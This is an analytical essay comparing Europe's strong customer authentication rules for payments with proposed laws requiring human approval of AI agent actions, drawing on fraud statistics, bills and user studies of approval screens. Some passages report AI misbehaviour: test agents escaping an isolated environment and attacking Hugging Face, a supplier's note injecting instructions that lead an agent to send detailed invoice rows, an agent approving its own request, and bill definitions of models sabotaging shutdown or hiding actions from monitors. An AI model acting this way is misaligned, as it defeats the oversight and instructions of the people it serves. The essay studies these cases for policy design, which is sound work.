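# What Europe's strong customer authentication rules teach about requiring human confirmation of AI actions

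## How strong customer authentication works and why it is compared with approving AI actions

Strong customer authentication (SCA) is a European Union legal requirement that banks and other payment providers verify a payer with at least two independent elements, such as a phone the payer owns and a fingerprint, before they carry out an electronic payment. The EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015 (PSD2) introduced the requirement, which took legal effect on 14 September 2019. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), or the "technical standards", sets out the detailed rules. Most people in Europe know SCA as the step in an online purchase when they approve the payment in their banking app. A provider may skip the check only if the payment falls outside the rule or the law exempts it.

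Lawmakers now propose a comparable step for AI agents, which are AI systems that act on someone's behalf, for example by making payments or changing files. Under such a confirmation requirement, a person would have to approve certain actions before the agent takes them. Europe has required a similar step in a mass market for years, and its regulators collect fraud data on it twice a year, so its payment rule is an obvious source of evidence on how a confirmation law might work in practice.

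### One online purchase

Suppose a shopper buys a €180 coat online and pays by card. The shop, or merchant, uses a payment provider called the acquirer to collect card payments. The shopper's card comes from a different provider, the issuer, which is usually a bank. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the acquirer and the issuer. Before the issuer releases any money, it has to establish that the person at the checkout is the cardholder. It normally does this through 3-D Secure, the card networks' protocol for authenticating online payers.

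When the shopper presses "pay", the merchant sends the issuer data about the transaction, the payment method and the device, according to *EMV® 3DS for E-Commerce* (2022), a promotional leaflet from EMVCo, the company that publishes the protocol's specification. In a white paper on the protocol, EMVCo says this data can include the browser's IP address, language, time zone and screen size, the billing and delivery addresses, and information about the cardholder's account with the merchant. The issuer can also have the merchant load an invisible page that fingerprints the browser, typically within five seconds. The request then travels from a server on the merchant's side to the card network and on to the issuer, according to customer documentation from Verifone, a payment technology company.

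If the data look ordinary and an exemption covers the payment, the issuer can let it through without asking the shopper anything, which the industry calls a "frictionless" flow. Otherwise it sends a challenge. Suppose it sends one for the coat. The bank's app opens on the shopper's phone, shows the name of the shop and the sum of €180, and asks for a fingerprint. The phone and the fingerprint are the two factors. If both are right, the system generates an authentication code, which the issuer will accept only once and only for that amount and payee (a rule known as dynamic linking). The European Commission's technical standards allow no more than five consecutive failed attempts before a block. They also forbid the issuer to reveal which factor was wrong, since that would help a thief.

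After a successful challenge, the result goes back to the merchant, and the acquirer asks the issuer to authorise the payment. The issuer can still refuse, for instance because the account is empty. A merchant can also skip 3-D Secure and go straight to authorisation, marking the payment as exempt or out of scope. The issuer decides whether to accept this, and if it disagrees, it replies with a special decline code. The merchant then has to send the payment back through 3-D Secure with a compulsory challenge, according to Visa's (2023) implementation guide for merchants and banks.

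All of this assumes that the shopper is present. For a subscription or a regular bill, the merchant triggers each payment under a mandate that the payer authenticated earlier. Payment firms call this a merchant-initiated transaction.

### What counts as a factor

The law recognises three kinds of element, and the two a provider uses must be of different kinds. Knowledge is something only the payer knows, such as a PIN. Possession is something only the payer has, such as a card reader or a phone registered with the bank. Inherence is something the payer is, in practice a fingerprint, face or voice.

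In June 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that had drafted the technical standards, issued an opinion on borderline cases. According to Visa's summary, the number and security code printed on a card count as neither knowledge nor possession, so the details that shoppers had long typed into checkout pages could not serve as even one of the two factors. A one-time passcode sent to a phone is evidence of possession, although the payer types it in like a password. Inherence includes behaviour, such as typing rhythm and the angle at which someone holds a phone. The British regulator goes further and accepts spending patterns.

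Under this last category, a bank could satisfy half of the requirement from the way a customer holds a phone. The legal test concerns who is present, and the customer can pass this part of it without consciously doing anything.

The elements must also be independent, so that breaking one does not help an attacker break the other. This is harder to ensure when the payer places and approves an order on the same phone. The European Commission allows this but requires providers to run the sensitive software in a separate secure environment and guard against tampering with the device. Providers must also monitor payments automatically, rather than rely on the payer alone. This monitoring must take account of stolen credentials, known fraud scenarios and signs of malware, and it must cover exempted payments too.

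### From directive to enforcement

Visa developed the first version of 3-D Secure, the technique the law later came to depend on, in 2001. The European Commission proposed PSD2 in July 2013, and the directive entered into force in January 2016. The *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on its technical advice* (2022) describes PSD2 as the first EU payments law to contain detailed security requirements. The technical standards followed in November 2017 and set the start date of 14 September 2019.

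The industry missed the legal deadline of 14 September 2019 for online card payments. In June 2019 the EBA had allowed national supervisors to delay enforcement, and in October it set 31 December 2020 as the end of the delay, but the legal deadline did not change. In a letter to chief executives, *Requirements for Strong Customer Authentication in card-not-present e-commerce transactions* (2019), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wrote that it could not change that deadline but would take no action before 14 March 2021 against firms that followed an agreed industry plan. It later granted six more months because of the coronavirus and, in *Deadline extension for Strong Customer Authentication*, another six because the industry was still not ready. The final British date, 14 March 2022, was thirty months after the legal deadline.

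Much of the difficulty lay with firms that the directive did not regulate. PSD2 makes payment providers responsible for authentication, but an issuer can challenge a shopper through 3-D Secure only if the shop's checkout can send the request and wait for the answer. Online merchants therefore had to change their systems, and some had not done so by September 2019. Some people in the industry also blamed the rule-makers, saying that the delays, additional standards and a series of EBA opinions had left them unsure what would comply. The complaint has some basis, since the EBA published its opinion on which elements count as factors twelve weeks before the rules legally took effect. Customers also had to act, because a bank cannot enrol people in a new authentication method without their cooperation.

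By the end of 2020, equipment was no longer the main obstacle to SCA. The EBA's *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* (2021) found that 98% of online merchants in the EU could support SCA and 88% of cards were enabled for it, although only 75% of customers had enrolled. Yet issuers in the median member state counted 60% of online card payments as non-compliant in the last quarter of the year. By April 2021, four months after the tolerance period ended, that figure was 11%. The EBA warned that some providers had misread the reporting instructions, so the exact figures may be inaccurate. But the size and timing of the fall suggest that many firms that could have complied earlier waited until a supervisor insisted.

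Visa dates full enforcement in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) from 31 December 2020. But according to Banco de España, some national authorities considered phasing the requirement in during early 2021, either by starting with larger payments or by treating exemptions flexibly. Any comparison of fraud before and after the deadline has to allow for a gradual start in some countries.

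In 2022, the EBA tried to close the gap in responsibility by advising that a revised PSD2 give card networks, payment gateways and merchants specific SCA duties, without requiring them to be licensed as payment firms. A law on AI actions could have the same problem. If it requires an agent's developer to obtain approval, the developer will still depend on the business that deploys the agent, and perhaps on the bank or software service where the action takes effect, to hold the action until the person responds.

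Even now that the requirement is well established, many payments are made without SCA. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the EBA and the European Central Bank, found that providers applied SCA to about 77% of credit transfers (payments that the payer sends from a bank account) by value in 2024, but to only 40% of electronic card payments by number. The card figure is lower partly because the law often lets providers skip the check for contactless payments in shops.

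### An agent and an invoice

Suppose a small manufacturer uses an AI agent to handle its bills. The agent reads an emailed invoice for €18,400 from a supplier, matches it to an order, and prepares a transfer to the account number on the invoice. On its own, the agent would send the money within seconds. Under a confirmation requirement, the firm would have to hold the transfer until a person, such as the finance manager, approved it.

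Like SCA, a law requiring human approval of AI actions inserts a compulsory human step before an automated process whose result may be hard to undo. Both also face opponents who adapt. The European Commission wrote the technical standards for SCA on the premise that fraud methods change constantly, and a criminal who wants the manufacturer's €18,400 will study the approval step as carefully as card thieves have studied the checkout. The firms that must add the step also lose money when it causes delay. Some of that loss is drop-off, the share of legitimate transactions that fail at the authentication step because the customer gives up, makes a mistake or meets a technical fault. Firms therefore have a reason to ask as rarely as the law permits, and EMVCo promotes the current version of 3-D Secure to merchants as a way to prevent fraud with minimal disruption. Approval fatigue is also a respectable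 reason to ask rarely, because people who face many requests tend to approve them without checking.

SCA and the approval of AI actions differ in what the human step can establish. SCA checks who is paying. According to the first recital of the technical standards, authentication should ensure that the user is "the legitimate user and therefore is giving consent" to the transfer. This infers consent from identity, which is mostly justified for the coat purchase because the shopper chose the coat a minute earlier and knows what it costs. SCA guards against a stranger with stolen card details, so once the issuer knows that the real cardholder is holding the phone, it has little reason to doubt that the cardholder wants to pay.

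For the invoice, the finance manager's identity is not in doubt, but confirming it is no longer enough to establish meaningful consent. The manager has to judge whether the brackets arrived, whether the agent read the total correctly, and whether the account number belongs to the supplier or to someone who broke into the supplier's email. The manager did not start the transfer and may be seeing it for the first time, so judging these things well takes information and some effort. Confirming an AI action requires deciding whether it should happen, and a second authentication factor does not improve that decision.

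In what regulators call manipulation of the payer, a fraudster deceives the victim into making a payment, which the victim then authenticates with their own phone and fingerprint. This is one of several types of fraud in payment law, but the equivalent problem for AI actions, a genuine approver who approves the wrong thing, would be the central one.

The difference also makes mistaken approvals of AI actions harder to measure than payment fraud. Cardholders have good reason to report charges they don't recognize, and providers can use those reports to calculate a fraud rate, which is the fraudulent share of all payments, by value or by number. Mistaken approvals have no equivalent rate. If the manager approves a genuine invoice for brackets the firm did not need, no victim comes forward, and reasonable people might disagree about whether the approval was a mistake. A regulator could record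 how often people refuse an agent's requests, but a low refusal rate could mean either that the agent is careful or that the manager is not paying attention.

Identity does matter for AI approvals in one respect, because the agent may be able to press the button itself. An agent that works in the manager's browser with the manager's passwords could approve its own request. The payment rule would apply here almost unchanged. A fingerprint on a separate phone that the agent can't access would be good evidence that a person had answered, though not that the manager had opened the invoice. A law requiring human approval of AI actions would also need the payment rule's requirement that a breach of one element leave the other reliable.

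## Which payments and which AI actions the rules cover

Article 97 of PSD2 requires payment providers to apply SCA when a customer accesses their payment account online, initiates an electronic payment, or does anything else through a remote channel that may carry a risk of fraud or other abuse. The last category includes actions that move no money. For example, a bank must authenticate anyone who changes a customer's list of trusted payees, because a thief who adds an accomplice to the list could empty the account later.

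Only an action by the payer triggers the requirement. A €3 coffee and a €30,000 car are both covered if the buyer pays electronically. The amount and the risk matter only when the provider determines whether it may use an exemption. The law still covers exempt payments and sets conditions for skipping the check. Payments outside its scope carry no such conditions, so it matters a good deal whether a provider labels a payment exempt or out of scope.

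### Payments outside the rule

Mail and telephone orders fall outside SCA because the payer does not initiate them electronically. For example, a customer who phones a hotel reads out a card number to a clerk, who types it into a terminal. The EU's legislators wrote in the directive's preamble that such payments did not need the same level of protection. They did not have in mind AI agents with synthetic voices, which could now phone the hotel and read out the card number. The hotel would process the payment as an ordinary telephone order.

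The rule also excludes payments that the payee starts, such as a direct debit in which a gas company collects what its customer owes. Merchant-initiated card payments are excluded too, provided the payer authenticated the original mandate. The rule does cover an ordinary online card purchase, even though the request for money reaches the issuer from the shop's side, because the EBA has clarified that the payer initiates such a purchase "through the payee".

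The duty also weakens in "one-leg-out" transactions, where one party's payment provider is outside the European Economic Area (EEA). A European issuer may want a shop on another continent to use 3-D Secure, but neither the issuer nor a European supervisor can force the shop to.

### Fraud where the rule ends

In 2024, the fraud rate for cards issued in the EEA was about 17 times higher when the counterpart was outside the EEA than for domestic payments, according to the EBA and ECB. They do not specify in their summary whether this rate is by value or by number. Payments to counterparts outside the EEA made up 30% of all card fraud by value.

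Missing authentication explains only part of the gap. Cross-border payments within the area also tend to have higher fraud rates than domestic ones, even though SCA applies to both. The two authorities suspect that providers in different countries cooperate too little against criminals. Outside the area, fraud rates were substantially higher even for card payments that went through SCA. Card thieves presumably have other reasons to prefer distant shops, so I would not expect worldwide SCA to close the whole gap.

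Within Europe, the rule's coverage also depends on how providers classify payments. Of the remote card payments made without SCA in 2024, providers reported 26% by number as outside the rule's scope and another 22% as merchant-initiated transactions, a separate category. Nearly half of these payments were therefore made without SCA because a provider considered the rule inapplicable, not because it used an exemption.

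The EBA and ECB consider the 26% too high and want further investigation into whether providers apply the law correctly. The EBA had already clarified that ordinary card purchases cannot be out of scope, and that providers should not report telephone and mail orders in this category. One-leg-out payments belong there, but the published data do not show how many there are. The share has fallen only slowly, from 31% in the first half of 2022 to 25% in the second half of 2024.

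Some providers may be filling in the form wrongly, which would do little harm. Others may be labelling ordinary purchases as out of scope, and so skipping SCA without meeting the conditions of any exemption. This is worth checking because payments in this category had a fraud rate of about 0.17% by value in 2024, the highest of any group of remote card payments without SCA and roughly five times the rate for card payments overall. The comparison with card payments overall is a little unfair, since the overall rate includes purchases in shops, where fraud is rarer, and this category probably contains many payments to riskier foreign merchants.

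A law on confirming AI actions would face both problems. An agent may run on a server in one country and change an account held in another, and the company operating it will often decide whether the law covers an action. If the company can put an action in a catch-all "out of scope" category without giving a reason, a regulator will have trouble telling honest classification from avoidance.

### Approval before each action

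Article 97 defines its scope by the action being taken, which laws on human control of AI rarely do. Most define theirs by the operator, the person affected, the purpose of the system or the size of the company. These laws also impose different duties, although politicians tend to describe them all as keeping a human in the loop. A law may require that people approve each action beforehand, review decisions about individuals, be able to intervene in a running system, or be able to shut it down.

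The nearest equivalent to SCA is a California bill, SB 833, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. In its final form, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 833* (2025), the bill applied to state agencies that use AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure, including dams, energy and water systems. Each agency would have had to ensure that a human monitored the AI in real time and approved "any plan or action" it proposed before execution.

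The word "any" is broad, and the bill set no minimum size or risk below which an agency could let an action through without prior approval. An AI system that balances a power grid, for example, could make thousands of small adjustments a day. The bill did make an exception where the agency's oversight staff determined that prior approval was "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system". The agency would then review the system's actions periodically instead.

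That exception had grown as the bill advanced. The March 2025 version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 833* (2025), limited it to existing systems, and only if human oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised them. By July, new systems could qualify too. Approval slows down every fast system to some degree, so an agency that disliked the requirement could probably have found grounds to escape it. Payment providers have less freedom, because they need a low measured fraud rate before they can skip SCA for a payment that looks low-risk, whereas SB 833 would have relied on the judgement of the agency's own employees.

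The word "plan" created another uncertainty. If an employee approved a plan for the night's pumping and the system then made a hundred changes under it, the bill did not settle whether each change would need its own approval. The bill also did not require the person giving approval to have any training, since the compulsory annual course was for the staff who administered the oversight process.

The July amendments also removed a duty to report AI incidents. GovBuddy's *SB 833* (2026), a page from a bill-tracking service, still shows the deleted wording. Organisations whose conduct could affect critical infrastructure would have had to report AI failures that contributed to a death, a serious injury, a significant disruption of more than an hour or a loss above $50,000, among other things. They would also have had to report, if known, the status of human oversight at the time and how effective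 it was in detecting or preventing the incident.

McNerney dropped these provisions because of concerns that included possible conflicts with other bills, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This appeared to satisfy the main objection of the industry groups opposing the bill. But the reports would have been the closest equivalent to the fraud data that European payment providers submit twice a year. The bill still required each agency's own oversight staff to do an annual assessment and send a summary to the state's Department of Technology, but the public could not obtain that summary. California would therefore have had little independent evidence of whether the approval step worked.

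The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it on 13 August 2026, the last action GovBuddy lists. The two-year legislative session has since closed, so the proposal would need a new bill to go further.

### Review of decisions about people

Colorado and California have both enacted laws that give people a role in automated decisions about other people. Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed that state's act on 14 May 2026. It replaces a 2024 law that legislators had been working to revise since it was signed, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

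Colorado's new AI act applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Companies that use these tools will have to give notice, keep records, explain individual decisions and provide for correction and "meaningful human review", according to Particle.news' summary, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* (2026).

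A rule's scope depends heavily on its definitions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology whose output people use in a decision "concerning an individual". It excludes calculators, simple spreadsheets and, more importantly, tools used solely to summarise, draft or present information for human review. A company might be tempted to describe a decision-making system as a summarising tool, much as a payment provider might call a purchase out of scope. To test that claim, a regulator would have to check whether the human reviewers ever departed from the summary.

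California's SB 947, also by McNerney, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision and the employer must give notice. The law firm Wiley describes these duties in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* and gives 1 July 2027 as the effective date. The bill became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, had promoted it as the first such law in the nation.

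SB 947 is in effect a form of prior approval, because the corroboration is part of making the decision. But it covers only a few kinds of decision, which an employer makes fairly rarely and about a named person. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on the subject in October 2025, calling its rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Two bills by one senator are weak evidence, but SB 947, which named specific decisions, became law, while SB 833, which covered "any plan or action", did not.

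### Powers to intervene and to shut down

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, but it generally does not require a person to approve an action before the system takes it. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

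A different rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a name on a watch list. Before the organisation using the system may act on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

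SCA uses two independent pieces of evidence to check one person's identity, while the AI Act's biometric rule requires two people to judge independently whether the machine is right. The second kind of check is much closer to what approving an AI action needs. It is also far more expensive than a fingerprint scan because a second trained employee must be paid, which may be why the Act requires it for only one use. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and critical infrastructure.

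In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) concerns what happens after something has gone wrong. It would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down altogether. The bill covers models whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at market prices, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. It exempts purely personal, academic or non-commercial use.

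The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a lesser measure after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Because shutting down a model may itself be dangerous if, say, a hospital depends on it, the bill would require the secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when setting the rules, and to consider gentler options such as moving an operation to a backup system.

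A shutdown power covers a case that an approval requirement cannot, because approval works only if the agent stops and waits for an answer. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) recounts the incident in an analysis of a different bill. About 700 agents carried out the attack, and a rule requiring them to ask for permission would not have been much use once they had escaped.

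### Permission to act for a user

That bill is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would give consumers the right to appoint an AI agent to act for them on large online platforms. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, would require users to authorise an agent expressly and in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to admit such agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would write rules to ensure that platforms can verify an agent's request and that users can easily withdraw permission.

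The user therefore approves the agent and the limits of its authority, but does not have to approve each purchase. The agent still could not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to keep real-time records, and it could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. Users could not waive these duties by any form of consent. A provider could not defend a foreseeably harmful purchase by pointing out that the user had clicked "approve". I think a confirmation law should borrow this idea.

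The FTC could also narrow the scope of access for particular commercial settings because of their implications for privacy, financial security and personal safety. It could conceivably use this power to require approval for certain purchases, but the draft does not oblige it to. The bill also has a gap in coverage similar to the one for telephone orders. It is written for agents that enter a platform through a separate interface, as Davis Wright Tremaine point out, and does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to the platform as the user.

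Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Lieu introduced his bill, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Singapore's government addressed approval by agents' users more directly in a voluntary framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations define significant checkpoints at which a human must approve an agent's actions.

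### One change at a water utility

Suppose an AI agent at a water treatment plant decides at 2 a.m. to lower the chlorine dose by a fifth because its sensors show cleaner water. If the sensors are wrong, thousands of people could drink unsafe water before anyone notices. The table shows how each law and bill applies to this change.

| Measure | Does it cover the change? | Must a person approve it first? |
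|---|---|---|
| California SB 833 (not enacted) | Yes, if a state agency runs the plant | Yes, unless staff find that approval is substantially disruptive |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (enacted) | No, because the decision does not concern an individual | No |
| California SB 947 (enacted) | No, because it covers only the discipline and dismissal of workers | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (enacted) | Possibly, if the agent is a safety component | No, but staff must be able to override or stop the agent |
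| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Only if the model and the company are large enough | No, but the government could order a shutdown after an incident |
| AI AGENT Act (bill) | No, because it covers agents acting for users of large online platforms | No |

Only SB 833 would have required approval, and not at most utilities. It defined an operator as a state agency, but most Californians get their water from a city, a local district or a private company. A city's plant would have been exempt even with the same chlorine, sensors and danger. A state agency could also have decided that waking someone at two in the morning for each adjustment was substantially disruptive, and reviewed the night's changes later, possibly after people had drunk the water.

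The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes AI that serves as a "safety component" in the supply of water. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect people or infrastructure but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. An agent that doses chlorine might fall outside this description because the plant cannot run without it. If so, the Act would require human oversight of the pressure monitor but not of the dosing agent.

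How the AI Kill Switch Act treated the case would depend largely on whether the agent had disobeyed its instructions. The Act's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a model that pursues an unintended goal by acting against its operator's instructions in critical infrastructure. An agent that lowered the dose against instructions might therefore qualify even if no one fell ill. An agent that lowered it within its instructions, because of a faulty sensor, would probably qualify only if it caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Yet the faulty sensor is the case in which a competent person might have prevented the harm if shown the readings beforehand.

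Lawmakers who want a person to approve this change at every plant would have to define the scope by the action, as Article 97 does. They could, for example, cover any change an AI system makes to the treatment of drinking water beyond limits set by the health authority. The rule would then apply regardless of who owned the plant or how much the model cost to train. A list of such actions would need regular updating as agents took on new work. A catch-all for other actions that risk serious harm, like the one in Article 97 for remote actions that risk fraud, would reduce the need for updates, but companies would be less sure when they had to ask for approval.

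Because of the same gaps, none of the six measures would require the finance manager to approve the €18,400 invoice payment by the manufacturer's agent. PSD2 is the only law that might require a person to be involved, because the firm would be initiating an electronic payment, but the firm's bank may be able to use an exemption for secure corporate payment systems.

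## What the person is shown and whether they check it

A law that requires a person to approve an action must also specify what that person sees before deciding. Article 97 of PSD2 does this for online payments through dynamic linking, which ties each approval to a specific amount and payee.

### Two fields and a code

When the shopper buys the €180 coat, the technical standards require the issuer to show them the payee and the amount. In a typical design, the shopper's fingerprint then unlocks a secret key on the phone, and the app uses the key to compute a code from the amount, the payee and a value that is never reused. The issuer checks this code against the payment the acquirer has requested. If someone has changed €180 to €1,800 or replaced the shop with another payee, the code no longer matches and the issuer must reject the code. The shopper would have to approve the new payment separately.

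The standards prescribe the result but not the technology, so providers may use other methods. They must also protect the amount and the payee from tampering at every stage, including on the screen, because a valid code doesn't protect the payer if malware has shown them a different sum.

The standards adapt the rule for payments whose amount is not final or that go to several payees. When a hotel blocks money on a card, the code covers the amount the guest agreed to block. When a firm approves a batch of salaries, one code covers the total and the listed payees. Under a literal reading of the rule, that code would stay valid if someone moved money from one employee's salary to another's. So even for payments, approving a batch protects less than approving each one separately.

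Dynamic linking suits payments because the amount and payee describe most of what a payment does. Sending €180 to a clothes shop has the same effect whatever else is on the shopper's phone. The shopper also knows what the amount and payee should be, so they can check both at a glance. An authentication request that arrives when the shopper isn't buying anything is itself a sign of possible fraud.

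The rule ensures that the issuer carries out the payment shown on the screen, but not that the payer looked at it. The EBA and ECB publish separate figures for payments with and without SCA, but these don't measure whether payers noticed the amount or the payee's name. A shopper who approves without looking will usually come to no harm, because only about one card payment in 7,000 was fraudulent in 2024.

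The finance manager learns much less about the €18,400 invoice from the same two fields, because a supplier's name and an amount do not show whether the firm has paid that account before. The two fields are enough to check a payment only if the person already knows what it is for.

### What a command or a plan leaves out

An agent's developer could compute an approval code from the exact text of a command, just as a bank's app computes one from an amount and a payee. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) design an approval screen that does something close to this. It shows the tool, file and recipient captured by a separate recorder instead of relying on the agent's description. Their system ties the approval to those details and checks again if any of them change.

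But the text of a command often reveals little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it lets the computer run whatever code the file contains. A useful approval code would therefore also have to cover the file's contents and anything the file downloads.

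The safety of other commands depends on facts that only the user knows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to delete all the temporary files in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the project is organised and how the user works, which no list of forbidden commands could capture.

Sometimes an action is dangerous because of the steps that led to it. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Text in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the detailed rows into a file and asking for permission to send it. The tool is permitted, the user has approved the recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending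 it would break the user's instruction.

Plans are also difficult to approve because agents revise them as they learn more. If every revision cancelled the approval, as any change does in payments, the agent would have to ask again each time, but if the approval survived revisions, it would cover steps that nobody had seen. California's SB 833 required approval of "any plan or action" but left open whether a revised plan would need new approval.

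A law on AI actions could therefore copy the binding but not the two fields. It could make an approval valid only for the action shown on the screen, together with any files that the action would run. The other information required on the screen would depend on the type of action. Someone approving the water plant's chlorine change would need to see the old dose, the new dose and the sensor readings behind the change. Someone approving a deletion would need to know which files would be deleted and whether a backup existed.

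### The requests people see now

Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was working. Most of these requests concern a single command. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows the exact command the computer will run, which programmers can often judge but most other people cannot. At the time of the review, ChatGPT's actions feature gave users no context when it asked them whether to allow an action.

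Some products show changes to files as a "diff", which lists the lines the agent would remove and add. Claude Code does this for edits, and the programming agent Devin does it for finished code. A diff shows the whole change, but the reader still has to work out what the new code will do when it runs.

Devin also asks the user to approve a plan before it starts. A plan is easier to read than a list of commands, and the user can object before the agent has done any work. But a plan is less exact, and people may forget this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do.

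Products also differ in the responses they allow. A payer who faces an SCA challenge can only approve or refuse. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets people edit an action before they approve it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who can change the details or add missing context, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). With such an option, the finance manager could correct the account number without rejecting the whole invoice.

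Developers have put the most informative displays on the requests people see least often. Wang and colleagues found that requests to approve a file edit show a diff and requests to approve a plan show the plan, while the everyday request to run a command usually shows a single line of raw text.

### When review fails

To learn how agents damage files, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of these, 158 described harm that someone had suffered, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet led to either. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

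User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting people tend to switch on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do. (At least six reports fall into both groups.) For example, one user asked OpenAI's Codex agent to replace a word in a file and received a request to approve a dense chain of shell commands. A line showing the word before and after would have been far more useful.

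In about three-quarters of these 105 cases, then, the main problem was that the person had switched the requests off, not that they had misread one. Clearer wording would have helped in those cases only indirectly, by giving people less reason to switch them off.

The counts do not measure how often review fails. People are more likely to post about lost files than about a bad command they noticed and refused, and nobody knows the total number of requests from which the 290 reports came. User review was also usually one of several causes, since the model's errors contributed to 168 cases and weaknesses in the surrounding software to 218.

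### An experiment with four screens

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen leads to better decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests from an agent. Six of the requests were legitimate, and six would have broken the user's instructions. The tasks involved email, calendars, cloud documents and purchasing, and some took the agent 12 steps.

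The plainest screen gave a short description of the action. Another added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The other two also included the user's original instructions and a record of everything the agent had done, in different arrangements. One was a chronological log. The other, which the researchers had designed, quoted the instructions at the top and combined the relevant steps into one statement just above the buttons. For the auditor's file, the statement said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The volunteer had to judge whether this broke the instructions.

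| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

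Each approval rate in the table is based on 120 decisions. With only a short description, the volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from giving them the facts. Unsafe approvals fell further, from 39 to 29 out of 120, when those facts were rearranged, but with so few people per screen the difference may be due to chance. After adjusting for the task, its length and the order of the requests, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

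The rearranged screen did not help volunteers catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 out of 30 of these with either layout, perhaps because one sentence cannot convey a long history.

A screen could stop every unsafe action by frightening people into refusing everything, so responses to legitimate requests matter as much as responses to unsafe ones. Volunteers still approved most legitimate requests, though approvals fell slightly, from 110 out of 120 with the short description to 103 with the rearranged facts. They also found the two fuller screens much more demanding, rating the workload at 43 or 44 out of 100, compared with 27 for the short description.

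The volunteers were unpaid and had no money, job or customer at stake, so they may have read less carefully than a finance manager would. But the session lasted only about 20 minutes and judging requests was the whole task, which may have made them read more carefully. Half of the requests were unsafe, while at work a dangerous one might come once in hundreds. The researchers expect habit to become the main risk when dangerous requests are that rare. They did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

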